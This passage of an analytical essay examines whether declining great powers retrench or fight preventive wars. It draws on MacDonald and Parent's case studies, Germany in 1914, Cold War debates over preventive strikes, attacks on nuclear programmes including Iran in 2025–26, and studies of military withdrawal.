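British officials did think about war with the United States. In 1903 a military attaché, Colonel Hubert Foster, wrote a secret report on how the Americans might invade Canada, and Lansdowne read it with great interest. The discussions Adams describes were about how Britain would defend itself if the Americans attacked, not about striking first to stop American growth.

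Britain avoided war with the United States partly because ministers disliked the idea. Balfour said during the Venezuelan crisis that such a war would have something of "the unnatural horror of a civil war", and both he and Chamberlain believed in the kinship of an "Anglo-Saxon" race. But Lansdowne conducted most of the negotiations, and his private letters contain no such sentiment, though he spoke of brotherhood in public when relations were tense. Since he made concessions readily without sharing the belief, strategic reasons were probably enough to produce the policy, although the belief made it easier to win support for it.

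The other reason is that, by Fisher's estimate, Britain would have lost. The case is therefore weak evidence that a declining power will spare a rival it could still defeat. Germany was a fairer test, because Britain had the stronger navy throughout. Fisher suggested to Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet before it grew too large, but the king told him he must be mad, and the idea never became policy.

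Britain also treated the rising United States and Germany differently in the same years. Yoder compares Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere with its opposition to Germany in the 1890s, which he classes as a limited form of prevention. Britain's overall decline cannot explain the difference. The United States was far away and could take over a region Britain was willing to leave, while Germany was building its fleet across the North Sea.

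### The six paired cases

MacDonald and Parent chose their six case studies so that some comparisons would hold the country constant and others would hold the depth of decline constant. The table lists the cases by depth, from the two shallow declines to the two deep ones.

| Case | What the government did | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1872 | Reformed the army, withdrew colonial garrisons, accepted arbitration with the United States | High rank and few potential allies |
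| Britain, 1908 | Relied on partners and kept the main fleet near home | A naval race with Germany |
| Russia, 1888 | Began with reform at home, then found an ally in France | Slow progress at home |
| France, 1893 | Began with reform at home, then turned to diplomacy | Less success abroad |
| Russia, 1903 | Stepped back in East Asia and settled with Britain | Refusal of deep and lasting reform at home |
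| France, 1925 | Shortened military service, left the Rhineland early, signed pacts with smaller states | No ally strong enough to help contain Germany |

In the first British case, too, some of the adjustment came before the date of decline. Edward Cardwell, the war secretary from 1868, brought troops home from self-governing colonies and reorganised the army. In 1871 Britain agreed to arbitration over damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards during the American Civil War, and the tribunal ruled for the United States. Ma reports that retrenchment helped Britain recover some of its vitality.

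Russia and France were responding to each other as well as to decline. Their alliance of 1894 eased the burden of facing Germany for both of them, but it also created the combination against which Selborne measured the British navy. Two successful adjustments thus added to the pressure that made Britain adjust, so the cases are less independent than they look.

Neither government kept to a modest foreign policy for long. In 1898 a French expedition challenged Britain at Fashoda on the Upper Nile, and France withdrew it after a crisis that brought the two countries close to war. Russia acquired Port Arthur in China the same year, then occupied Manchuria in 1900 and refused to leave, which set it on course for war with Japan. A study that scores each decline separately will tend to count a cutback as a success even if the government overreaches before its next decline.

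### Why Russia and France fell short

In the two cases that fell short of the theory, Ma notes that both countries went on to suffer major defeats, and concludes that a power in deep decline has the smallest margin for error. This explains why falling short had such serious consequences, but not why the two countries fell short.

In their medium declines, Russia had already struggled more at home after 1888 and France more abroad after 1893. Each country therefore faced the same kind of obstacle twice, although the depth of its decline and the other powers around it had changed. Four cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that the obstacles depended more on the country than on the stage of its decline.

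Russia's political system stood in the way of thorough reform. After the revolution of 1905 Nicholas II conceded a parliament, and in 1907 he changed the electoral law to make it more obedient. Thorough reform would have reduced the power of the people who had to approve it, whereas leaving Manchuria and dividing Persia into spheres of influence with Britain did not.

France cut military service to one year in 1928 and left the Rhineland in 1930, five years before the Treaty of Versailles required it to. These moves were safe only if another country helped contain Germany. The US Senate had never approved the guarantee President Wilson offered in 1919. Britain guaranteed the Franco-German border at Locarno in 1925 but kept no army ready to defend it, and a decade later British concessions to Germany left France with even less support. The smaller states that did sign pacts with France needed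 protection themselves. Haynes would say that France had no successor state, and his theory explains this case better than one based on the depth of decline.

### A recovery that frightened Germany

Zelikow thinks MacDonald and Parent don't take the warning from the Russian case far enough. Within a decade of its defeat by Japan, Russia had the fourth-largest economy in the world and a national income 97 per cent of Britain's. In 1912 it began a large armaments programme that it expected to complete in 1917. Russian leaders felt they had been forced to back down in one Balkan crisis after another since 1908, which helps explain their harder line in 1914.

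Germans dreaded Russia's renewal. On 7 July 1914, soon after promising to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg discussed the situation with his aide Kurt Riezler, whose diary records their worry over Russia's fast-growing military power and the weakening of Austria. Zelikow thinks Russia's renewal and the fears it caused in Germany helped shape the crisis, though he does not believe that Bethmann was planning a preventive war at that point.

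He infers that success can endanger a retrenching state more than decline does. One case is weak evidence for that, and Russia alarmed Germany by rearming, which a recovering state need not do. But Fearon describes the same German fear in his account of 1914, and Russia's successful retrenchment had helped cause it. Retrenchment can therefore postpone a dangerous shift in power and make a neighbour the declining power instead. Since MacDonald and Parent look for war close to the date of decline, a war eleven years after it does not count against retrenchment in their data.

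### The United States as a test

MacDonald and Parent made a forecast only for the United States. According to Ma, in their 2018 book they expected China to overtake the United States within about ten years, causing a shallow American decline. They predicted that the Trump administration would continue the retrenchment begun under President Obama. It would do so mainly at home, by restraining military spending and reorganising forces, while carefully reducing foreign commitments and avoiding isolationism.

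According to Ma, early events fit this forecast. From 2011 the Obama administration slowed the growth of military spending for five years in a row and changed how it bought weapons and deployed forces abroad, although it never announced a strategy of retrenchment.

MacDonald and Parent acknowledge in their 2024 article that whether American decline has happened depends on the measure. Adjusted for price differences between countries, as in Maddison's historical figures, China's economy passed America's in the 2010s. At market exchange rates, the American economy was still much larger in 2025. Ma doubted in 2020 that the United States would decline at all within the forecast period. The prediction is therefore hard to refute, because retrenchment would confirm it and a failure to retrench could mean that the decline had not yet begun.

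The strongest evidence that the United States has cut back is the drawdown in the Middle East, where American troop numbers had fallen by about nine-tenths by 2024. In Europe they had fallen to a quarter of their Cold War peak. MacDonald and Parent stress how expensive the old policy was, citing a congressional report that put appropriations for operations in Iraq and Afghanistan at more than $1.6 trillion over thirteen years, or about $123 billion a year.

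But most of the soldiers in the Middle East at the peak were there to fight two wars, and armies shrink when wars end whether or not a country is in decline. If the United States spends the savings on competition with China, it has set priorities, as Britain did when it moved ships to the North Sea. It has not retrenched by MacDonald and Parent's definition, because the overall cost of its foreign policy has not fallen.

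### Threatening to leave and leaving

Blankenship (2025), in *Achieving Burden-Sharing*, distinguishes retrenchment, in which the United States reduces its protection whatever allies do, from "conditionality", in which it threatens to reduce protection unless they spend more. If the threat works, the United States keeps its commitment, and its own burden may not shrink even though allies spend more.

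In 1971 President Nixon withdrew an American infantry division from South Korea and threatened further withdrawals to push the country towards defending itself. President Carter promised during his 1976 campaign to withdraw American ground troops, but opposition in Congress and his own administration stopped him. South Korea still raised its defence spending substantially because it had expected the troops to leave.

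Blankenship also explains why orderly withdrawals are rare. If the United States says it will leave once its allies are strong enough, they can keep it there by staying weak. If it leaves before they are ready, an adversary may take advantage. He thinks both approaches work only on allies that feel threatened, which fits Canada's refusal in 1902 to pay for the Royal Navy.

In 2025 and early 2026 the United States both pressed its allies to do more for their own defence and withdrew some of its forces. In June 2025, after years of American complaints and threats, NATO members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. That October the US Army brought home a brigade from Romania and its neighbours without replacing it. In December the White House published a National Security Strategy that called for moving forces away from regions that had become less important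 to American security. Under the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, European allies would take the main responsibility for their own conventional defence, and South Korea for defending itself against the North. As stated, this policy is burden-shifting of the kind MacDonald and Parent predicted.

Restraint in military spending was forecast to be the main form of American retrenchment, but that part of the forecast has proved the least accurate. The administration sought about $1 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2026, and in January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion for the following year.

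Recent American uses of force don't fit a policy of retrenchment either. The December 2025 strategy announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the old American claim to keep outside powers out of the hemisphere, and in January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president in Caracas. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it had about 40,000 troops in the Middle East, well above the level MacDonald and Parent had called prudent a year earlier, though they had warned that a wider war in the region could draw the United States back.

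Congress also restricted the administration's ability to reduce American forces below 76,000 in Europe and 28,500 in South Korea, in its defence act of December 2025. American legislators have now obstructed troop withdrawals from South Korea under two presidents almost fifty years apart, although MacDonald and Parent argue that domestic opponents seldom delay retrenchment for long.

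## When declining powers fought or stayed put

The best evidence that declining powers fight comes from states that MacDonald and Parent did not count as declining. Germany had overtaken Britain in GDP only a few years before 1914, yet its leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong for them.

### Germany's deadline

Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces. Russia was building railways towards its western frontier, partly with French loans, and each new line would shorten the time Germany had. German generals expected the plan to stop working by about 1917, when Russia would complete its armaments programme. They feared a decline much more like the sudden fall in Fearon's model than the slow loss of a few points of GDP share.

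Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to act before then. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912 he called war unavoidable and added "the sooner the better". Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that there was no alternative to a preventive war while Germany still had a chance of winning. Jagow remembered disagreeing. Later in the war Bethmann Hollweg admitted to the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". The generals had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

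Historians still dispute whether the war was preventive. Fritz Fischer, whose work started the modern argument in the 1960s, held that German leaders wanted a war for mastery of the continent and had been preparing for one since the meeting of December 1912. But Bethmann did not attend that meeting, and the admiral who recorded it thought it had achieved almost nothing. In July 1914 Bethmann hoped that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia without Russia intervening. At the end of the month he urged Vienna to halt in Belgrade and negotiate, while Moltke urged it to mobilise against Russia. Zelikow thinks that in early July Bethmann and his colleagues were just trying to support their ally, "not very thoughtfully".

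The documents don't settle the matter. Jagow and Bethmann both spoke after the war had begun, when they had good reason to blame the generals. Riezler's diary entries for July 1914, which record the chancellor's worry about Russia, survive on loose sheets, and the historian Bernd Sösemann has argued that Riezler may have reworked them later. On balance, Moltke probably wanted a preventive war, while Bethmann would rather have avoided war but accepted the risk because he expected a later one to be worse. Even this milder version, which is close to Fearon's, is a problem for MacDonald and Parent, because it means fear of decline can cause a war without anyone planning an attack.

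MacDonald and Parent's rule leaves out Germany in 1914 because Russia had not yet overtaken it. Any rule that counts states only after they lose rank will tend to leave out those that fight early. Suppose ten great powers each expect a rival to overtake them, and three attack first. If those wars prevent the overtaking, a list of states that lost rank will include only the seven that waited, and the rate of preventive war will appear to be zero instead of 30 per cent.

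### Austria-Hungary and Japan

Austria-Hungary feared losing its hold on the Balkans. Serbia had almost doubled its territory in the Balkan wars of 1912–13, and officials in Vienna worried that it would win the loyalty of the South Slavs under Habsburg rule. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of staff, called for war against Serbia more than twenty times in 1913. Because Serbia was not a great power, Austria-Hungary's decline relative to it does not appear in rankings of great powers. Austria-Hungary is a clearer case than Germany of a government choosing war to stop its own decline, although it wanted only a small war against Serbia.

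In 1941 Japan faced a shortage of fuel and a worsening naval balance. The United States, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, stopped that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had enough oil in storage for about two years. Congress had voted in 1940 for a huge expansion of the American navy. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in late 1941 but would fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

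Japan could have ended the embargo by accommodating the United States, but that required withdrawing from Indochina and from China, where it had been fighting since 1937. Its leaders instead attacked a country whose economy was several times larger. Much of Japan's decline, unlike Germany's in 1914, came from a policy that its rival could reverse. An embargo meant to restrain a state may therefore give it a reason to go to war before it becomes too weak to fight.

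If none of the three wars is already in MacDonald and Parent's count, adding them all to the eighteen cases would raise the share of declines with a war from 6–22 per cent to 19–33 per cent. That would be unfair, because it adds only cases remembered for their wars. A fair revision would also add declines that leaders foresaw and met peacefully.

Allison's list of twelve wars between ruling and rising powers supports the view that shifts in power are dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that declining powers attack, because rising powers started some of the wars. According to the Belfer Center file, King Francis I of France, then the ruling power, rallied allies to invade Habsburg lands after Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor in 1519, and he ended up as Charles's prisoner. But when the Habsburgs were the ruling power, the rising Ottomans invaded Hungary, and a century later a rising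 Sweden attacked the Habsburgs in Germany. The Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, justified his attack as self-defence against a ruling power that was trying to contain him.

### The American debate about attacking the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The United States still had a much larger economy, but it was losing its ability to attack the Soviet Union without suffering a nuclear attack in return. By later estimates, the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and the Soviet Union had about five, so the odds in a war would soon be worse for the United States than they were then.

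Some Americans argued publicly for preventive war. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in August 1950 that Americans should become "aggressors for peace", and the administration disowned his speech. Truman removed Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, after Anderson told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

The idea of preventive war came back after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. At the end of 1954, the Eisenhower administration rejected preventive war in its basic security policy.

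Truman and Ridgway rejected preventive war on moral grounds, but the military case for it was also weak. NSC 68, a 1950 strategic review led by Paul Nitze's policy planning staff at the State Department, said that atomic bombing probably would not force the Soviet government to surrender and that Soviet troops could still overrun much of Europe and Asia. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do if they won and were responsible for a starving, ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

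The debate is good evidence that a state with an enormous military advantage can let that advantage shrink without going to war. It is weaker evidence of what the United States would have done if it had expected an easy victory. The United States also had a decent alternative to war, which was to keep building nuclear weapons. Its stockpile grew more than fivefold between 1950 and 1954, so waiting weakened it more slowly than the advocates of war had predicted.

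The same officials who rejected preventive war were willing to take large risks. *Stuck Onshore*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, on the risk that Western rearmament would provoke a Soviet attack. "That is a chance we have to run," he told colleagues. Nitze later recalled that his department wanted to rearm quickly while the Soviet atomic stockpile was still small, and accepted a higher risk of general war to do so. A count of wars started and avoided leaves out such decisions, which resemble what Bethmann seems to have done in 1914. The main difference may be that the Soviet Union did not respond with an attack.

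### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A rival's first nuclear weapon can cause the kind of abrupt loss that Fearon considers most dangerous, even if the rival is much weaker overall. The stronger state may also be able to prevent the loss by bombing a few buildings instead of fighting a full war. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann finds more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British raid in 1942 on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway.

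Most of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s during a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Such raids are weak evidence of whether fear of a future bomb would lead a state to attack in peacetime. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. It presumably treats American strikes on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing conflict. A related study by Fuhrmann and Kreps covers sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007.

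Their statistical article, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers 1941 to 2000 and also includes attacks that states seriously considered. A case qualifies if a leader authorised a strike that never happened, if a government asked another state to help with one, or if leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for one in private. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann's chapter describes these cases, among others, in which a state considered a strike outside a war and did not carry it out:

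| State considering a strike | Target | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Officials judged the military costs too high |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Egypt had plans to destroy the Dimona facility |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Moscow contemplated a strike during a border crisis |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked for American help and got no positive reply |
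| Libya | Israel | 1981 | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | The two sides reached a diplomatic agreement |

Fuhrmann also mentions Pakistani plans against India and South Korean plans against the North. That makes nine pairs of states in which one considered a strike but did not carry it out, and two in which one attacked in peacetime. The true share of attacks may be lower, because a bombing is hard to hide while a government can keep a rejected plan secret for decades.

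The article reports that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's histories, in which the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea because of the military costs, and India held back because it feared international condemnation. The conflict may be partly because the statistics group attacks that were only considered with those that were carried out. The American debate about China would then count as a case of targeting, even though cost helped prevent the attack. Costs may deter leaders from ordering a strike much more than from considering one.

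### The American debate about China, 1963–64

President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would get a nuclear bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps report that he expected China's type of government and ideological fervour to make it more aggressive once it had one. According to Fuhrmann, the options under discussion included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants.

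Kennedy also hoped for Soviet help. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take or accept action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following spring argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than attack China without provocation, although they remained open to joint action with the Soviet Union. China exploded its first bomb that October.

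The State Department study cast doubt on whether the United States would lose much. This matters for the theory because the case for preventive war depends on a forecast of serious decline, and officials can disagree about the forecast as well as the response. Five years later, the Soviet Union considered striking China, which by then had nuclear weapons and was fighting Soviet forces on the border, but it also held back.

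### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States, its nuclear facilities were widely dispersed and it might have secret ones. Neither Israel nor the United States launched an open military attack on the nuclear programme for the next thirteen years. Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire in 2024, which gave them the history of violence they had lacked in 2012. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war.

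Iran was by then close to being able to build a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) points out that being this close can deter enemies, who may fear that pressure will make the state finish the weapon, but can also invite a preventive attack. Iran's experience suggests that a country can frighten its enemies by getting close to a bomb but still be too far from one to deter them.

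According to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, in talks held after the strikes, in February 2026, the United States demanded that Iran end all enrichment, limit its long-range missiles and stop supporting armed groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah. Iran would discuss only nuclear issues. Steve Witkoff, the American negotiator, claimed that Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb, but independent experts rejected this. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, and explosions followed at American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar.

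The fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 7–8 April. Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, analysed satellite images and found that the attackers had hit between six and nine nuclear-related sites in 2026. Most of the confirmed or suspected nuclear targets were related to building the weapon itself, because the 2025 strikes had already wrecked the main enrichment plants. The institute saw no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment.

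But bombing had not removed the uranium Iran had already enriched. The Washington Institute, a think tank, judged during the campaign that Iran still had material for several weapons and that air strikes alone were unlikely to stop Iran from using it. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. In August, Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who thought the stockpile might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

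By September the war was escalating again, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), and President Trump was threatening a site called Pickaxe Mountain. On 9 November International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported that negotiations were continuing but that Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad. This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem. Iran cannot easily prove that it will never use the material, and it cannot be sure that its enemies will leave it alone if it gives the material up.

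### Whether cheap force is easier to use

A limited strike can make sense for a state that would never choose war. Suppose a state would lose 10 units if its rival got the bomb and 12 if it fought a war to prevent that. A strike that loses the state 2 units and has an even chance of stopping the programme has an expected loss of 7, which is better than doing nothing. If the strike might also set off the full war, which would stop the programme, it is still worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below about 43 per cent.

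Israel's two peacetime raids, on Iraq and Syria, fit this reasoning well. Each country's nuclear programme depended on one main reactor. The 1981 raid on Iraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but neither raid led to a war. The United States decided against striking China and North Korea, which could hit back hard.

Leaders may reject a preventive strike even when it would be easy to carry out. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the air force, but he refused because attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor alone. Both governments thought the raid was feasible, so they chose differently because of how threatened each felt and how much it cared about the political consequences.

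The historical record therefore gives some support to the idea that states use limited force more readily than war, mainly against weak targets. Established nuclear powers considered attacking another great power's nuclear forces or programme three times (the United States against the Soviet Union and China, and the Soviet Union against China), and refrained each time. Iran also shows that a state can underestimate the consequences of a limited strike. The attacks of June 2025 lasted twelve days but left enough of the problem unresolved that a campaign of more than five weeks followed the next year.

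Strikes tend to delay a nuclear programme most when it is still far from producing a bomb, which is also when the attacker's legal case is weakest. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and that a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. The attacker then faces the same decline with less information about it.

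### Why the United States could not leave Europe

Great powers sometimes try to retrench and fail. *Stuck Onshore* examines the American attempt to withdraw from Western Europe in the decade after 1945. The United States was not in decline, but like a declining power, it wanted to hand a costly commitment to its allies. In 1949 a senator asked Acheson whether the new NATO alliance meant keeping substantial numbers of American troops in Europe more or less permanently. He answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'". Eisenhower, as NATO's first supreme commander, wrote that the whole project would have failed if the troops were still there in ten years.

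The plan depended on West Germany, which had no army. France was trying to expand from five divisions to twenty by the end of 1953, but American analysts estimated that the continental allies would still have only about 10 per cent as many artillery pieces and 30 per cent as many armoured vehicles as the Soviet bloc. The analysts thought West Germany could support about a million soldiers in peacetime. NATO also needed to fight as far east as possible, on West German soil, because Soviet forces would quickly overrun fixed positions further back.

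*Stuck Onshore* argues that this solution created its own danger. A country needs years to build an army, and a hostile neighbour has a reason to attack before the army is ready. The ally next to that neighbour would suffer most, so it hesitates to arm. Allies further back fear losing their buffer, so they obstruct the plan too. The great power can promise protection, but the enemy might win before help arrives.

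Much evidence indicates that Western governments took the danger of a Soviet preventive war seriously. In January 1951 the French prime minister, René Pleven, told American leaders that thoughtful French people were asking why the Russians would not attack before the Western build-up was complete. British intelligence thought that German rearmament might provoke a preventive war, and the CIA expected Moscow to consider one if it could not stop rearmament in other ways. In October 1950 the Soviet government had declared that it would "not acquiesce" in the revival of a regular German army.

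When Acheson demanded German units in September 1950, France replied with a plan for a European army in which Germans would serve in battalions of no more than about a thousand men. General Omar Bradley thought that mixing nationalities in units smaller than a division would cause "wild disorder". Jules Moch, the French defence minister, later acknowledged that the plan was meant to prevent German rearmament. The United States accepted a modified version. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, then demanded an end to the occupation in return for soldiers, and the talks dragged on.

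Meanwhile the United States sent more troops, although it had made their deployment conditional on early German rearmament. The French parliament rejected the European army in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and rearmed under strict limits, inside an alliance that American forces dominated. The Soviet Union disliked this much less than a European army led by Germany, because American troops would keep German power under control. Eisenhower then tried to share nuclear weapons with the allies so that American troops could leave, but West Germany backed away during the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, and the Kennedy administration gave up on withdrawal.

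*Stuck Onshore* disputes the usual explanation for weak allied armies, that allies let the United States pay, by pointing out that France rearmed heavily and that American officials made credible threats to leave. This is fair evidence against free-riding, but it is harder to rule out that French leaders acted from fear of Germany, which had invaded their country in 1940. They might have blocked a German army even if no Soviet attack had been likely. The British and American assessments show that it was reasonable to fear the Soviets, but not that this fear was the main reason for French obstruction. The settlement of 1955 fits both motives, because American troops in Germany could restrain the Germans as well as deter the Russians. Adenauer's delays are better evidence for the paper's argument, since he did not have the same reason to fear German power, though he also used them to win concessions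 on sovereignty.

If the argument is even partly right, a declining power needs an ally that is willing, has a large economy, and is safe while it arms. Neither Haynes's idea of a successor state nor MacDonald and Parent's condition of available allies makes the need for safety explicit. *Stuck Onshore* describes Europe as a good candidate for American withdrawal today. It expresses less confidence about East Asia, where China's growing ability to keep American forces at a distance could leave a nearby ally such as South Korea exposed while it arms.

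## What happened to powers that pulled back

Six of the fifteen declining powers that retrenched later regained their former rank, according to MacDonald and Parent's 2011 Belfer Center brief, while none of the three that did not retrench recovered. MacDonald and Parent take this as evidence that retrenchment works. If they are right, a declining state has much less reason to risk starting a war.

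### Recovery and luck

Only three of the eighteen powers did not retrench, so the comparison group is very small. All six powers that recovered had retrenched. If retrenchment made no difference, the chance that all three non-retrenching powers would be among the twelve that never recovered is 12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16, or about 27 per cent.

The fifteen include four powers whose retrenchment is disputed. The brief gives recovery figures only for all fifteen and does not name the six states that recovered, so it is unclear whether any of the six were disputed cases. If all six were among the other eleven, a split that favourable to retrenchment would occur by chance only about 2.5 per cent of the time. If one of the six was a disputed case, a split at least as favourable as the resulting one would occur by chance about 20 per cent of the time.

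MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book also has only three powers to compare with those that retrenched. Of its sixteen cases, two kept to the status quo and one expanded, according to the count quoted in *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump*, a review in the conservative American magazine The Federalist.

A state can also regain its rank because of its rival's misfortune. By Maddison's estimates, Germany's economy was larger than Britain's in 1913 but smaller in 1919, after Germany had lost the First World War. Britain's earlier settlements with France and Russia helped it win that war, but Britain would also have regained its GDP rank if Germany had collapsed for some other reason. Retrenchment does not guarantee safety either. France cut back after 1925 and Russia after 1903, and both later suffered major defeats.

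### Choosing a safe moment

In *Should we stay or should we go*, Atkinson and Williford (2016) looked more directly at whether rivals exploit retrenchment. They define retrenchment as falling military spending, whether the cuts are to foreign commitments or to the army at home. Using data from 1870 to 2007, they found that great powers that retrenched had shorter economic declines and were less often the target of predatory attacks.

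But governments choose when to retrench, and a state with peaceful borders can reduce its army more easily than one with a hostile neighbour. Retrenching states may therefore suffer fewer attacks because they were in less danger to begin with. In the invented figures below, retrenchment makes an attack more likely in both safe and dangerous surroundings, yet retrenching states are attacked less often overall.

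| Surroundings | Retrenching states attacked | Other states attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Dangerous | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 24 of 100 (24%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

A statistical study can correct for this if it measures how much danger each state faced. That is hard to do fully, because leaders also rely on secret intelligence and their own judgement of a rival.

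Haynes argues, in Parent's summary, that a declining state leaves a region earlier if a compatible successor can take over. Two of MacDonald and Parent's four conditions for retrenchment, available allies and strong defences, also describe places that a state can leave safely. If these theories are right about why states retrench, the good record of retrenching states is partly due to their surroundings. That record is weak evidence of what would happen to a government without capable allies, though it may reassure one that has them.

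*Security With Solvency* concludes from two American cases that retrenchment is more likely to succeed than fail, but it defines failure as the inability to leave a commitment and free resources for more urgent threats. By that standard, the American withdrawal from Southeast Asia could count as a success even though South Vietnam ceased to exist.

### Withdrawing troops without losing authority

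Graefrath argues that rivals gain when a great power loses its authority over a place, and that a great power can withdraw its troops without losing that authority. Authority in his sense requires the power to coerce and enough legitimacy that local governments usually comply without being forced. The United States has both in much of Latin America without a large permanent garrison. A rival that tries to take over such a region risks war with the great power and resistance from the local population.

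Each of his four types of withdrawal has a historical example.

| | Partial withdrawal | Complete withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Military presence only | Cutting back: the United States in South Korea, 1970s | Delegating: the Soviet Union in Romania, 1950s |
| Military, economic and diplomatic presence | Downsizing: the United States in Western Europe, 1990s | Abandoning: Britain in India, 1947–48 |

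Graefrath expects a great power to keep its authority in most cases of the first three types, and he supports this with one case of each.

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 troops from South Korea, having found a complete withdrawal impractical. It compensated South Korea with a written guarantee of support against a Northern attack, a promise to withdraw no more troops, and $3 billion in extra military aid over five years. Soviet leaders did not see the withdrawal as an opportunity. Because the aid reduced the savings, the withdrawal fits Graefrath's definition of retrenchment more clearly than MacDonald and Parent's, which requires overall costs to fall.

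When the last Soviet troops left Romania in 1958, American officials considered it a minor move, and diplomats in Bucharest reported that most Romanians were apathetic about it. Soviet forces were still close enough to return, and the Romanian government was still loyal. But Graefrath's account stops too early. Romania established relations with West Germany in 1967 against Soviet wishes and refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia the next year. The West did not take over Romania, so his main claim still holds, but the Soviet Union lost much of its control over Romanian foreign policy.

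The average number of American troops in Europe fell from 311,870 in 1986–90 to 109,452 in 1996–2000. The United States also encouraged European integration and let Europeans take more of the economic initiative, but it remained the leading power in NATO. This case is weak evidence that a power can withdraw safely when a rival is ready to take advantage, because the Soviet Union had just collapsed.

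Graefrath calls his cases plausibility probes, meaning that they show his argument deserves a proper test. None of them involves a great power in acute decline, and the two he treats as exceptions are a bigger problem for his argument. In one, the United States handed the war in Vietnam to a government that could not survive alone, which he sets aside as a wartime withdrawal. In the other, limited Soviet withdrawals under Gorbachev led to the loss of all Eastern Europe. He explains this by saying that the Soviet Union had become too weak to count as a great power, but severely weakened states are the ones that most need to retrench.

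He also argues that attempts at delegation rarely fail, because governments delegate only when they are nearly certain it will work. If so, the successful cases he describes show that leaders can recognise a safe withdrawal when they have a choice. Those cases are less useful for predicting what happens when a state has run out of money and has to leave anyway.

Graefrath argues that even abandoning a place need not help a rival, because local states tend to resist whoever tries to take over. No great power replaced Britain in India, but perhaps a million people died in the partition that accompanied Britain's departure. A measure based on rivals' gains leaves out those deaths.

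### The case for staying

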